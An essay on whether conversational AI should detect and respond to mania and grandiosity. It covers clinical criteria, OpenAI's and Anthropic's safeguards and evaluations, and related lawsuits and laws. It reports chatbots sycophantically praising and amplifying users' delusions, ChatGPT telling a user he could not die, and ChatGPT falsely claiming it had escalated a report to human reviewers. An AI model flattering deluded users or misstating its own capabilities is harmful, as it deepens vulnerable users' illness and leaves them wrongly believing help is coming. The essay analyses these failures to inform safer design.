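# Should conversational AI detect and respond to signs of grandiosity or mania?

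## What mania and grandiosity are, and what a chatbot can see of them

Mania is a sustained period of abnormally high or irritable mood and energy that is severe enough to disrupt a person's life. Its signs include little need for sleep, racing thoughts and risky acts. Grandiosity is an inflated sense of one's own powers, importance or mission. The two often occur together, though either can occur alone. People in both states talk to chatbots, and some chatbots have praised their beliefs and added to them.

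### Manic and hypomanic episodes

Many psychiatrists diagnose mania with the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders. According to the medical reference work StatPearls, the manual defines a manic episode as a distinct period of persistently elevated or irritable mood, with more activity or energy than usual, that lasts at least seven days in a row or puts the person in hospital. The person must also show at least three of these seven symptoms, or four if the mood is irritable:

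- inflated self-esteem or grandiosity
- less need for sleep
- unusual talkativeness
- racing thoughts, or ideas that jump from one to the next
- distractibility
- a surge of activity at work, socially or sexually, or plain restlessness
- risky behavior, such as spending sprees or foolish investments

To count as mania, the symptoms must impair the person's work or social life or require hospital care, and they must not result from a drug or a medical condition. Hypomania, the milder state, has the same symptom list but needs to last only four days. It does not cause marked impairment, but it must be a clear change from the person's usual self that other people can observe. An episode with delusions or hallucinations is mania by definition. The clinical handbook Hopkins Guides adds that mood is volatile in both states and that even euphoria usually has irritability underneath, so a manic person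 may not sound happy.

Most of these criteria concern how a person is over several days compared with how they normally are, and one excited message at three in the morning doesn't meet any of them.

Grandiosity is one of the diagnostic symptoms of mania and hypomania, but a person can meet the criteria without it. *Low self-recognition and awareness of past hypomanic and manic episodes* (Regeer, Kupka and colleagues, 2015) covers 40 people from a Dutch population survey whom clinical interviews had identified as having bipolar disorder at some point in their lives. Of these, 39 had experienced elevated mood, 34 increased activity, 28 inflated self-esteem or grandiosity, and 11 risky behavior. The sample is small, but it suggests that a chatbot checking only for grandiose claims would miss a fair number of manic and hypomanic people.

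Episodes of mania or hypomania are the defining feature of bipolar disorder, where they usually alternate with depression. A single manic episode is enough for a diagnosis of bipolar I; bipolar II involves hypomania and major depression, without mania. According to international survey figures in StatPearls, about 0.6% of people have bipolar I at some point in their lives, 0.4% have bipolar II, and another 1.4% have a form that falls short of the full criteria. More than 70% of people with the disorder show signs of it before age 25. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Bipolar disorder* (2025) estimates that 37 million people, or about 1 in 200, live with the condition.

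Most people with bipolar disorder are not manic on any given day. Ferrari, Saha and colleagues (2012), in *Health states for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder*, pooled six studies and estimated that 23% of people with bipolar disorder were in a manic state, with an uncertainty range of 10% to 39%. They called the figure indicative only, and some of the studies counted anyone who had been manic over a period longer than the preceding month, which would raise the estimate. Multiplying 23% by WHO's estimate of the prevalence of bipolar disorder gives about 1,100 manic people per million, with a range of 500 to 2,000 that reflects only the uncertainty in the pooled figure. A chatbot's users may not resemble the general population, and manic people, who tend to sleep little and talk a lot, probably send more than their share of messages, though we can only guess how many more.

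### From confidence to delusion

Grandiosity has no threshold as definite as the seven days used for mania. A founder who overrates a new company's chances is at the mild end of the scale, and someone who feels destined for greatness is further along. The far end is the grandiose delusion, a false belief in one's special power, identity or mission that is held firmly against the evidence. Louise Isham and Daniel Freeman, clinical psychologists at Oxford who have done much of the recent research on these beliefs, treat delusions as the severe end of a spectrum that includes the whole population.

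How grandiose a person is depends only partly on what they believe. *Paranoia and Grandiosity in the General Population* measured grandiosity with four questions, including whether people ever feel destined to be important. The score combined their yes or no answers with how convinced they were, how much the thought preoccupied them and how much it distressed them. Two people could therefore write the same sentence to a chatbot and have very different scores.

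Conviction alone does not separate patients from other people. *The Difficulties of Grandiose Delusions* (Isham, Loe and colleagues, 2023) compared about 360 patients with psychosis and 1,399 members of the public, all of whom had scored high on a grandiosity questionnaire. The patients averaged 67% and the public group 66% when asked how strongly they believed in their own exceptional abilities, role or mission. The public group was recruited through social media advertisements, and more than half reported a history of mental health difficulties, so it does not represent people without such difficulties. Some of its members may also have been right about their talents.

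Grandiose delusions are most typical of mania, but they also occur in other conditions. In *Delusional Themes Across Affective and Non-Affective Psychoses*, 20% of patients with mania had them, against 7% of those with schizophrenia and 6% of those with delusional disorder, a condition in which fixed false beliefs are the main symptom. *Understanding, treating, and renaming grandiose delusions* (Isham, Griffith and colleagues, 2019) cites much higher figures, about two thirds of people with bipolar disorder and half of those with schizophrenia. The figures may differ so much because some researchers count delusions during one episode and others count them over a lifetime. In both papers, the delusions are more common in mania or bipolar disorder than in schizophrenia. Illicit drugs, prescribed medicines and some physical illnesses can also produce symptoms like those of bipolar disorder,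 according to MSD Manuals' *Bipolar Disorders*.

The cause can differ even between two episodes in the same person. Isham and colleagues interviewed a woman who had twice believed that God had chosen her to fight evil. During one episode her mood had risen, she was sleeping less and she was full of energy. She recalled no particularly high mood during the other, when her father had left, her mother had broken down and she was looking after two younger sisters. A chatbot reading only her account of the mission could not have told which episode she was describing.

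### Why the beliefs matter to the people who hold them

That woman was one of 15 patients interviewed in 2019, all of whom described their belief as deeply meaningful. It gave them purpose, belonging or identity, or helped them make sense of something strange or painful. A man who believed he worked undercover for the security services felt useful to society. Few felt very superior to others, and Isham and colleagues proposed "delusions of exceptionality" as a better name. One patient, who had believed he could become the next Messiah, said he had not looked for evidence against the idea because "I didn't want it to be false".

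*The meaning in grandiose delusions* (Isham, Loe and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this held more widely, using a new questionnaire given to patients and the public. It found three kinds of meaning: coherence (life makes sense), purpose (there is something to work toward) and significance (life is worth living). Of 348 patients with high grandiosity scores, 69% agreed at least moderately that the belief gave them a reason to live. In a statistical model, meaning accounted for 53.5% of the variation in how grandiose patients were and 27.4% of the variation in how convinced they were. Everyone answered only once, so the survey cannot show that meaning keeps the belief going. A stronger belief may instead feel more meaningful.

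In the interviews, patients also described harm from these beliefs, including trying to fly, going home with strangers they took for God, dropping out of university and feeling suicidal. In the 2023 survey, Isham and colleagues found that 78% of patients with grandiose delusions reported some harm from them in the previous six months, and 55% had at some time wanted help. So a person may depend on a belief that is also harming them. Isham and colleagues warn that trying to change such a belief without replacing what it provides could also do harm, so flatly contradicting it is not clearly the right response.

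### Loss of insight

Clinicians use the word insight for a person's awareness that they are ill, or that a belief may be a symptom. Mania tends to take it away. Of the 40 respondents Regeer and colleagues questioned, 33 recognized that they had had depressive episodes, but only 9 recognized a past manic or hypomanic one. Recognition was no more common among the 14 people with bipolar I, the more severe form of the disorder. Only 3 of them recognized an episode, although 7 had been in hospital for mania, so at least 4 of those hospitalized did not recognize their mania. Among the 31 respondents who did not recognize a manic or hypomanic episode, the most common explanation, given by 14, was that these had been pleasant and productive times. Five attributed them to their personality.

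Most of these people were well when they answered, so the study measures hindsight. Insight is probably worse during an episode. *Factors Associated With Insight Toward Illness in Patients With Bipolar Disorder* (Chang and Huang, 2025) assessed 52 patients being treated for a manic episode in a Taiwanese hospital and found a correlation of 0.81 between the severity of the mania and the lack of insight. Part of that correlation arises because the severity scale includes a rating of insight. But patients with more severe overactivity or faster, more abundant speech also had less insight, and those ratings don't include insight. The patients had been in hospital for about three weeks on average when they were assessed, so many of them had already begun to recover.

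This matters more for a chatbot than for a doctor. A doctor can call a spouse, and a colleague or a sister can notice a change, but a chatbot usually hears only from the user, who may be the person least able to notice the state. Asking "are you manic?" is therefore unlikely to help. Asking about particular signs might help more, because the Dutch respondents readily described their symptoms in the interview but did not recognize that they added up to an episode.

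Even people who know their illness well may not want to stop a manic episode. Pontin, Peters and colleagues (2009) interviewed patients and mental health workers for *Enhanced relapse prevention for bipolar disorder*. The workers were teaching some of the patients to spot early warning signs, the changes that come before a full episode. Both groups valued the training, but some patients were not motivated to prevent mania.

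### What reaches a chatbot

The Young Mania Rating Scale, which Chang and Huang used, gives an idea of what a clinician assesses. It has 11 items: mood, activity and energy, sexual interest, sleep, irritability, speech, the flow of thought, the content of plans, disruptive or aggressive behavior, appearance, and insight. Some of these come across in typed messages, but many do not unless the user mentions them or the chatbot asks.

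| Sign | What a text chatbot can observe | What it cannot, unless told |
|---|---|---|
| Grandiose ideas | The claims and plans themselves | Whether they are true, or part of a novel or a joke |
| Talkativeness | Length, number and pace of messages | How much the person talks elsewhere |
| Racing thoughts | Abrupt changes of topic, unfinished ideas | The speed and pressure of the voice |
| Little sleep | The hour of each message, if the system supplies it | Whether the person has slept, or works nights |
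| High or irritable mood | Word choice, capitals, anger at the chatbot | Face, voice, dress and movement |
| Risky behavior | Purchases or trips the person mentions | Bank balance, driving, sexual behavior |
| Change from usual | Differences over weeks, if the chatbot has memory | The person's life before the first chat, and what relatives have noticed |

Each observable sign has an innocent explanation. A long message may be a pasted report, and a user who writes at 4 a.m. may be a nurse on a break or a traveler whose account shows the wrong time zone. A chatbot with a voice mode could in principle also use the speed and loudness of speech, though someone may talk fast out of habit.

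The last row of the table is probably the most important and the hardest to fill. The diagnostic criteria require a change from the person's normal state, and early warning signs differ from one person to the next, as Pontin and colleagues note. A chatbot without memory has no record of how a user normally behaves, so it can only compare them with people in general. A person who always writes twenty messages an hour will look unusual by that standard even when well. A chatbot with memory could compare this week's messages with last month's, but it would have to keep a record from which someone might infer the user's state of mind.

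### Four tasks and three views

"Detect and respond" sounds like one function, but it covers four tasks that a company could adopt or refuse separately.

- **Noticing within a conversation.** The model that writes the replies picks up signs in the text in front of it. The result need not go anywhere except into the next reply.
- **Scanning traffic with a classifier.** A classifier is a separate model that reads messages from many users and flags those of a given kind. It typically gives each message or conversation a score, and the company decides how high a score must be to count. A flag may set off an automatic step or go to staff, and it can leave a record attached to a user's account.
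- **Changing the reply.** The chatbot might ask about sleep, decline to endorse a claim or suggest waiting before a big purchase. None of this strictly requires detection. A developer could put a rule against confirming any user's special mission into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation begins, and it would apply to everyone.
- **Telling a third party.** The company or the chatbot contacts a relative, a doctor or the emergency services. The information leaves the conversation and nobody can call it back.

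Mistakes do much more harm in some of these tasks than in others. A healthy user can brush off an unnecessary question about sleep in a few seconds, but an unnecessary call to that user's family could damage a marriage or a career. The call may therefore require much stronger evidence than the question.

Changing the reply matters partly because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Developers tune chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate agreement highly. Most users get some unearned praise for something like an essay. A user who believes they have made a world-saving discovery may get praise for that too, then build on it in the next message and get more. Such a user may not want a second opinion. One patient told Isham and colleagues that she would completely "dismiss and ignore" other people's advice while she believed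 she was God.

There are three views on what a chatbot should do. The first is that it should look for signs of mania and grandiosity and act on them, because the person often cannot see the danger. The second is that it should change how it replies to grandiose claims and risky plans without judging whether the person is ill. The third is that it should leave adults alone unless they have asked for this kind of help.

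## The case for looking for signs and acting on them

On the first view, the company should step in because its chatbot may be making the user's episode worse and it can see the conversation as it happens. The user may be unable to tell that anything is wrong, and at 4 a.m. there may be nobody else to notice. A sister who saw her brother planning to spend his savings on a divine mission would say something. On this view, a company whose chatbot is helping him plan has even more reason to intervene.

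In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, the clinicians Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) argue that a vulnerable user, heavy use and a sycophantic chatbot can together create a foreseeable risk of delusions, which companies can therefore work to prevent. They want platforms to detect unusually intense use, prompt the user to take a break or sleep, and connect the user quickly to a human when signs of risk appear. They also want companies to explain when and why a safeguard switches on, test for harm before release, and report harmful events afterwards. An opinion essay in Undark (2025) argues that a chatbot's obligations depend on the conversations it sustains, whether or not it is marketed as therapy. When cues of psychosis appear, the essay says, the chatbot should stop mirroring the delusion and direct the person to human support.

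Chatbots may encourage grandiosity themselves, which strengthens the case for acting on it. A Stanford team that analyzed the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm concluded that chatbots "readily make grandiose claims about users". OpenAI also had some early warning. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March 2025 from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe to them.

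### Steven Adler's proposals

The most detailed proposals from a former insider come from Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI for four years. Adler read all of a million-word conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner who came to believe he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) sets out what companies should learn from it.

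One recommendation is that companies act on the warnings their own tools produce. Adler told Fortune that OpenAI had classifiers capable of detecting that ChatGPT was over-validating Brooks, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop" (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). If so, OpenAI was already looking for signs of the problem but did not act on them.

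Adler also wants companies to staff their support teams to handle users in crisis, though he accepts that these teams face an enormous volume of messages and that many staff have no training for this. After Brooks recovered, he wrote to OpenAI to report severe psychological harm and offered his transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered about him. When he wrote back that this was not about personality settings, he received a general message about chatbots making mistakes. A third attempt went no better. OpenAI did not need a classifier to detect the problem, because Brooks had described it plainly.

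Adler also wants chatbots to be truthful about what they can do. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report the conversation, it told him it had escalated the matter and that humans would review it. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no such ability. A distressed person who wrongly thinks help is coming may stop looking for it. Adler suggests giving the model an up-to-date list of its features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly.

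The remaining proposals deal with long sessions. Adler would have the chatbot nudge users to leave a very long chat for a new one and be slower to ask the follow-up questions that keep a chat going. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows. It told Nolan that the Brooks conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved ChatGPT's responses to people in distress.

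Very little of this requires deciding whether a user is manic. The classifier Adler describes evaluated ChatGPT's replies, and the nudges could go to every user with a long session.

### OpenAI's program of October 2025

OpenAI went further and set out to recognize mania itself. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a program that covers psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The company estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency.

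OpenAI first wrote guides, which it calls taxonomies, that list the features of sensitive conversations and describe good and bad replies. The mental health taxonomy covers psychosis and mania, as well as milder signs such as an isolated delusion. OpenAI then used real conversations, user research and specially built tests to measure how often ChatGPT fell short.

More than 170 outside psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed to the approach by writing ideal replies, rating the replies of different models, or giving general guidance. OpenAI then retrained the model and made the new version ChatGPT's default on October 3, 2025. It also changed its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. Under the new text, models should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to distress, and should respond "safely and empathetically"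 to possible signs of delusion or mania.

OpenAI also changed the product around the model. ChatGPT could now move sensitive conversations from other models to a safer one, which some users resented. OpenAI widened access to crisis hotlines and added gentle reminders to take a break during long sessions. It then measured again, and planned to keep repeating the cycle.

OpenAI published one sample reply to a deluded user, who is terrified that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and begs for help. ChatGPT answers that no aircraft can do that, offers a grounding exercise and suggests talking to a professional or a trusted friend. The reply is reasonable, but the case is easier in one respect than many manic ones, because the user wants the experience to stop. Someone who enjoys believing they have new powers has no obvious reason to try a grounding exercise.

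OpenAI reported these results for psychosis, mania and related symptoms:

| Conversations tested | Older model | Result for the October model | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging conversations in recent ChatGPT traffic | GPT-5 as released in August 2025 | 65% fewer non-compliant replies (estimate) | OpenAI, using its taxonomies |
| Challenging mental health conversations (n=677) | GPT-4o | 39% fewer undesired replies | Clinicians |
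| More than 1,000 deliberately hard conversations | GPT-5 as released in August 2025 | 92% compliant, up from 27% | Automated grader |

### What counts as a compliant reply

The jump from 27% to 92% is the most striking figure but probably the least informative. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the scores as 0.273 and 0.926 and explains that a language model checked each reply for anything that OpenAI's own policy disallows. A reply could therefore be cold, unconvincing or useless to a manic person and still pass.

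The choice of cases also exaggerates the gain. OpenAI built the test around conversations in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies, so the older model was almost certain to score low. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

Clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated evaluation did. The failure rate in the automated evaluation fell from about 73% to 7%, a drop of roughly nine tenths, whereas clinicians saw a drop of 39%, or about six undesired replies from the new model for every ten from GPT-4o. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the clinicians used GPT-4o as their baseline and may have read different conversations. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate for its estimate from real traffic, so the 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

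Across the program's three areas, clinicians agreed on whether a reply was good 71% to 77% of the time, well above the 50% expected from coin tosses. Because they sometimes disagreed, training a model to reply as clinicians want involves choosing which clinicians to follow, and OpenAI made that choice here.

OpenAI wrote the policy, built the tests and published the scores. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Adler's warning that AI companies will be more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. The figures still deserve consideration, and the clinicians' ratings in particular suggest a real improvement. But none of the tests measured whether users later slept, saw a doctor or kept their savings.

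### What has changed since

When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, it confirmed that checks for delusions, psychosis and mania were now part of the safety review before each launch. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, it changed the tests to use simulated users who carry on an extended conversation and react to what the model writes. This suits the problem better since, as Morrin et al. (2026) emphasize, the mental health risk in chatbot use develops over time.

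OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers its August models, lists scores on the new test of between 97.7% and 99.6% for six versions of ChatGPT's models, with 98.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are the percentage of individual messages that break no policy. At 98.1%, a conversation with 50 replies would contain about one violation on average, although real users would usually prompt fewer because the simulated ones are deliberately difficult. The scores have not risen steadily, since GPT-5.3 Instant had already reached 98.4%.

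OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the simulated mental health conversations. OpenAI also taught Astra how to respond to signs of mental health problems as part of its general training in values. OpenAI still measures compliance with policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, had objected to this measure in *GPT 5.5* (2026), arguing that it leaves out whether the response helps or harms the user.

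Outside testing was less reassuring. Axios' *Chatbots still pose mental health risks* reports that the Seattle company Mpathic found in May 2026 that leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide, but still struggled when risks were subtle or emerged over a long conversation. Signs of early mania often appear in these ways.

OpenAI's two most ambitious additions of 2026 do not cover mania. The first, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), lets an adult nominate a friend or relative to receive alerts, and that person must accept. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message without any of the chat. Only self-harm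 triggers an alert, so a user with bipolar disorder cannot ask ChatGPT to alert their spouse if the user stops sleeping and begins to talk about a mission.

The second addition to ChatGPT is "safety summaries", which OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes as short factual notes about worrying things a user wrote in earlier conversations. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time. In its tests across several conversations, they improved the rate of safe replies by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. The notes cover only those two kinds of risk, and OpenAI says it may explore extending them to areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

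This gap is odd because such notes might help most with mania. A suicidal message can be alarming on its own, but mania shows mainly as a change from the person's usual self.

### What the law requires

American law has so far dealt with mania linked to chatbots mainly through lawsuits. Brooks was one of seven plaintiffs who filed suits against OpenAI in California in November 2025. Another, Jacob Irwin of Wisconsin, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusion about a scientific breakthrough and that he was hospitalized with mania. Citing product liability, negligence and consumer protection law, the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI designed a product that was dangerous to people like them, failed to warn them and did not take reasonable care.

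These are allegations, and causation will be hard to prove. Olisaeloka and colleagues point out that unrecognized symptoms may drive a person to use a chatbot heavily, which may then make the illness worse. A court would have to separate the two effects. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* reported that a court had brought a number of mental health cases over ChatGPT into a single California proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more. That step did not decide who is right. OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment until the facts emerged in court.

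In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other companies about sycophantic and delusional chatbot outputs. They asked for independent audits, procedures for reporting incidents and notices to users whom such outputs might have harmed, and warned that companies without adequate safeguards might be breaking existing state law. The letter itself creates no new duty. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* counts seven complaints alleging that chatbots caused or amplified delusions and paranoia, all made to the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law.

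New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires a protocol for the same risks, which ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* described as a duty to redirect suicidal users to emergency help. As enacted, neither law requires a company to detect mania or delusions, so neither covers a manic user who is planning to give away a house but has no thoughts of suicide. A bipartisan group of U.S. senators introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, but that bill is mainly about protecting minors, and most manic users are adults.

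OpenAI's program for mania therefore goes beyond what these statutes require, and OpenAI could narrow it without violating them. But lawsuits and the warning from the attorneys general give the company reasons not to.

### Does being able to notice create a duty to look?

A company's ability to see a conversation does not usually give it a duty to look for signs of mania or act on them. An email provider could scan its customers' messages for such signs, but few people think it must. In most American states, a bystander has no general legal duty to rescue a stranger, but courts often treat a person who helped create the danger differently. The case for detecting and responding to mania is therefore stronger if it rests on the ways a chatbot may have helped create the danger than if it rests only on the company's ability to see the conversation.

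A chatbot company is more like a bartender than a bystander. In many states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer, because it pours the drinks. A chatbot likewise writes half of the conversation. If its replies strengthen a delusion, the company is a participant, and it can't excuse itself by saying it never checked how the user was doing. This comparison holds only if chatbots make episodes worse. If heavy use is only a symptom, the company is more like an email provider, at least as long as its chatbot doesn't confirm the delusion.

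Even if the company contributes to the problem, its first duty is to monitor its own product. It could scan ChatGPT's replies for excessive praise, as the classifiers in Adler's account did, without judging the user. The attorneys general also wrote about what chatbots produce. Supporters of the second view, who want to change the reply without judging the person, could accept all of this.

Looking for signs in the user is justified only if the right reply sometimes depends on the user's state. It doesn't always. ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to think that he could not die, which is wrong to tell anyone, so a rule against it requires no detection. Help with a resignation letter is different. Most people who ask for it should simply get it, but if someone has hardly slept in four days and has just discovered a calling, pausing to ask about sleep might save their job. A chatbot that never considers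 the user's state will treat the two requests alike. The case for detection is most persuasive when, as here, the request is ordinary and the danger comes from the user's condition.

Any duty to look for signs also depends on whether an AI can detect them reliably. OpenAI concedes that it must accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of rare cases, and that when a condition is rare enough, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Because of these false alarms, a duty to look, if there is one, doesn't imply a duty to tell anyone else.

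Companies may also have a legal incentive not to look. A company that scans for mania and ignores the result looks worse in court than one that never scanned, because its own records show what it knew. This is why Adler's account of the disconnected classifiers is damaging to OpenAI. A cautious legal department might conclude that it is safest not to build a classifier at all. A law that required companies to look for mania, as New York's does for suicide, would remove that incentive, but it would also make them scan adults' conversations for signs of illness whether or not those adults wanted it.

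## The case for changing the reply without judging the person

On the middle view, the right reply is usually the same whether or not the user is ill, so a company could avoid much of that scanning. A chatbot should not flatter anyone, should test large claims before agreeing with them, and should express concern when a user describes something worrying. It should not decide that the user is ill, or tell them that they are.

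Someone might write at 3 a.m. that they have a new theory of gravity and will email it to fifty physicists before breakfast. A good reply would ask what the theory predicts that existing ones don't, work through one prediction, point out the first step that fails, and suggest sending it to one physicist first. That reply suits both a retired engineer with a hobby and someone on a fourth night without sleep. It would even help someone whose theory was right write a better email.

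If the same reply is best for everyone, a chatbot would gain nothing from even a perfect test for mania, and an imperfect test could only make its replies worse. A chatbot that adapts its reply to a guess about the user can treat a healthy enthusiast as a patient, or encourage someone whose manic episode it has missed. Giving both people the same honest reply avoids both mistakes. But this works only where one reply suits both, and it may not in the case of the sleepless user's resignation letter.

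Beliefs about the chatbot are easier to answer than most. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) notes that the AI often becomes the object of a delusion as well as the medium for expressing it. A user might believe, for example, that the chatbot has woken up and chosen them as its messenger. The chatbot can reply that it has chosen nobody, which is true whatever the user's state of mind.

### Anthropic's instructions to Claude

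Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published enough of its instructions to serve as a worked example. The blogger Simon Willison noted in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026) that, as of April 2026, it was the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts for its consumer chatbots. The published text isn't complete. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), Willison reports asking Claude Fable 5.1 about a feature that the published prompt no longer mentions, and it described further instructions for particular tools. The prompts also apply only to Anthropic's own website and apps, so a company that builds a product on Claude has to write its own.

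Three versions of Anthropic's system prompts from 2026 show how the instructions on mania have developed. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) includes the April text for Opus 4.7, its *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has the September text for that model, and its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has a November text for Opus 5. All three prompts are in English.

| Instruction to Claude | Opus 4.7 (April) | Fable 5.1 (September) | Opus 5 (November) |
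|---|---|---|---|
| On noticing signs of mania, avoid reinforcing the beliefs and share concerns openly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Don't treat reasonable disagreement as detachment from reality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Validate emotions without validating false beliefs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Raise concerns without going back over the conversation or its own earlier behavior | No | Yes | Yes |
| Don't name a diagnosis the user hasn't disclosed | No | Yes | No |
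| Avoid claims about anyone's mental state | No | Yes | No |
| Avoid safety assessment questions in a suspected crisis | Yes | No | Yes |

Anthropic's instruction on mania has barely changed since April. It applies when Claude notices signs that someone is "unknowingly experiencing" symptoms such as mania or psychosis, so Claude has to be alert to illness, as supporters of detection want. But its reply should be close to what the middle view recommends for anyone. It should avoid endorsing the belief, explain what is worrying, and perhaps suggest a professional or a trusted person. Some of Anthropic's other instructions apply whether or not Claude notices such signs. Claude should be willing to push back on any user, and it should make no negative assumptions about their judgment.

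The line about reasonable disagreement protects people who argue back. People tend to defend their pet theories, so a chatbot that tests claims will face a lot of argument. If Claude treated persistence as a symptom, every defense of a theory would count as evidence of illness. Claude still has to decide which disagreement is reasonable.

The ban on naming diagnoses arose from conversations about suicide and self-harm, not mania. In the June 2026 system card, or test report, for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic says its policy experts found that Mythos 5 was more likely than its predecessor to give users in such conversations a label they had not disclosed, such as describing their distress as depression. Anthropic changed the prompt before releasing Fable 5 to the public, and the labeling became less frequent. For Opus 5, Anthropic states only that Claude cannot diagnose anyone. The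 stricter ban therefore looks more like a fix for one line of models than a settled position on what a chatbot may tell people about their health.

### Noticing without naming

Under the Fable 5.1 prompt, Claude should notice signs of mania and share its concerns openly, but avoid claims about the user's mental state. Taken strictly, these instructions conflict, because "I'm worried that you're losing touch with reality" is a claim about someone's mental state. Anthropic justifies the restriction on the grounds that Claude depends on what the user types and cannot verify it. But it still lets Claude describe what the person is going through and suggest a doctor or therapist, without using a clinical label.

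Claude would have to state the worrying facts without the conclusion it draws from them. It might write that six hours of sleep since Sunday is very little, and that it would worry about anyone signing a lease in that condition. The user can correct a mistaken fact (perhaps they meant six hours a night) and has no diagnosis to take offense at. But even this is awkward, because Anthropic tells Claude to avoid recounting the conversation when it raises such concerns, and adds in the Opus 5 prompt that quoting or paraphrasing users can come across as rude. If Claude left out the facts as well as the conclusion, its concern would be very vague.

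The prompts for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 also tell Claude to avoid "safety assessment questions" if it suspects a mental health crisis. Anthropic probably means questions about suicide risk. If Claude also avoided questions about sleep, it couldn't ask one of the few questions that might help it or the user see what was happening.

Claude's honesty is open to question if it suspects mania but expresses concern only about the user's sleep, because this can hide a good deal. However, the suspicion rests on one person's typed account, and drugs, physical illness or a newborn baby could explain the same facts. A friend with no medical training would often stop at the same point. This restraint mainly disadvantages people in a first episode. Like most of Regeer and colleagues' respondents, they may not see that their symptoms add up to an episode, and the Fable 5.1 prompt prevents Claude from making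 that connection for them, so they get only a general suggestion to see someone. Claude can be franker with a user who has already mentioned a bipolar diagnosis, because the prompt bans only labels the user hasn't raised.

A partial remedy would be for the AI to tell the user that doctors take several nights of high energy despite little sleep seriously, and that the cause may be treatable. This gives the person a reason to call a doctor this week without naming a condition.

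The instruction not to go back over earlier replies is harder to defend on the middle view's own terms. If Claude has spent an hour praising a theory, the user needs to know that the praise was unfounded. Anthropic doesn't give its reason in the prompt, but it may want to avoid long, self-accusing replies that frighten the user or start an argument about who wrote what. A one-sentence correction would avoid most of those problems. Without one, a sudden change from praise to concern may look arbitrary or even sinister to a user who is already suspicious.

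### Whether a model can change course

The middle view also requires a model to stop agreeing once it has started. Anthropic tested this by having its 4.5 models continue real conversations that users had with older Claude models and shared through a feedback button. This test is harder than a fresh conversation because the model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. The same situation can arise in ordinary use when people switch models in the middle of a chat.

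The results were poor where the older model may have been sycophantic and much better where the user was struggling:

| Model continuing the conversation | Appropriate course correction, possible sycophancy | Appropriate response, mental health struggles or self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 10% | 91% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 16.5% | 73% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 37% | Not reported |

Anthropic used a broad set of conversations for the sycophancy test, not just those with bad replies. Some may have needed no correction, so the 10% does not mean that Opus 4.5 failed nine times out of ten. Anthropic also ran the self-harm tests without the system prompt and probably did the same for sycophancy, in which case Opus 4.5 did not have the instructions on mania. The comparison between models is more informative, and Opus 4.5 did worst on sycophancy despite doing very well on self-harm. Many manic users are delighted,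 so they don't give a model the obvious reason to change direction that a user in despair does.

Anthropic attributes the pattern to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, found in testing that this could feel excessive, and reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. That is a reasonable choice for most users, who don't want an argument over minor requests. But the middle view depends on general honesty, which can annoy users in ordinary conversations, and a company that competes for users has a reason to avoid annoying them.

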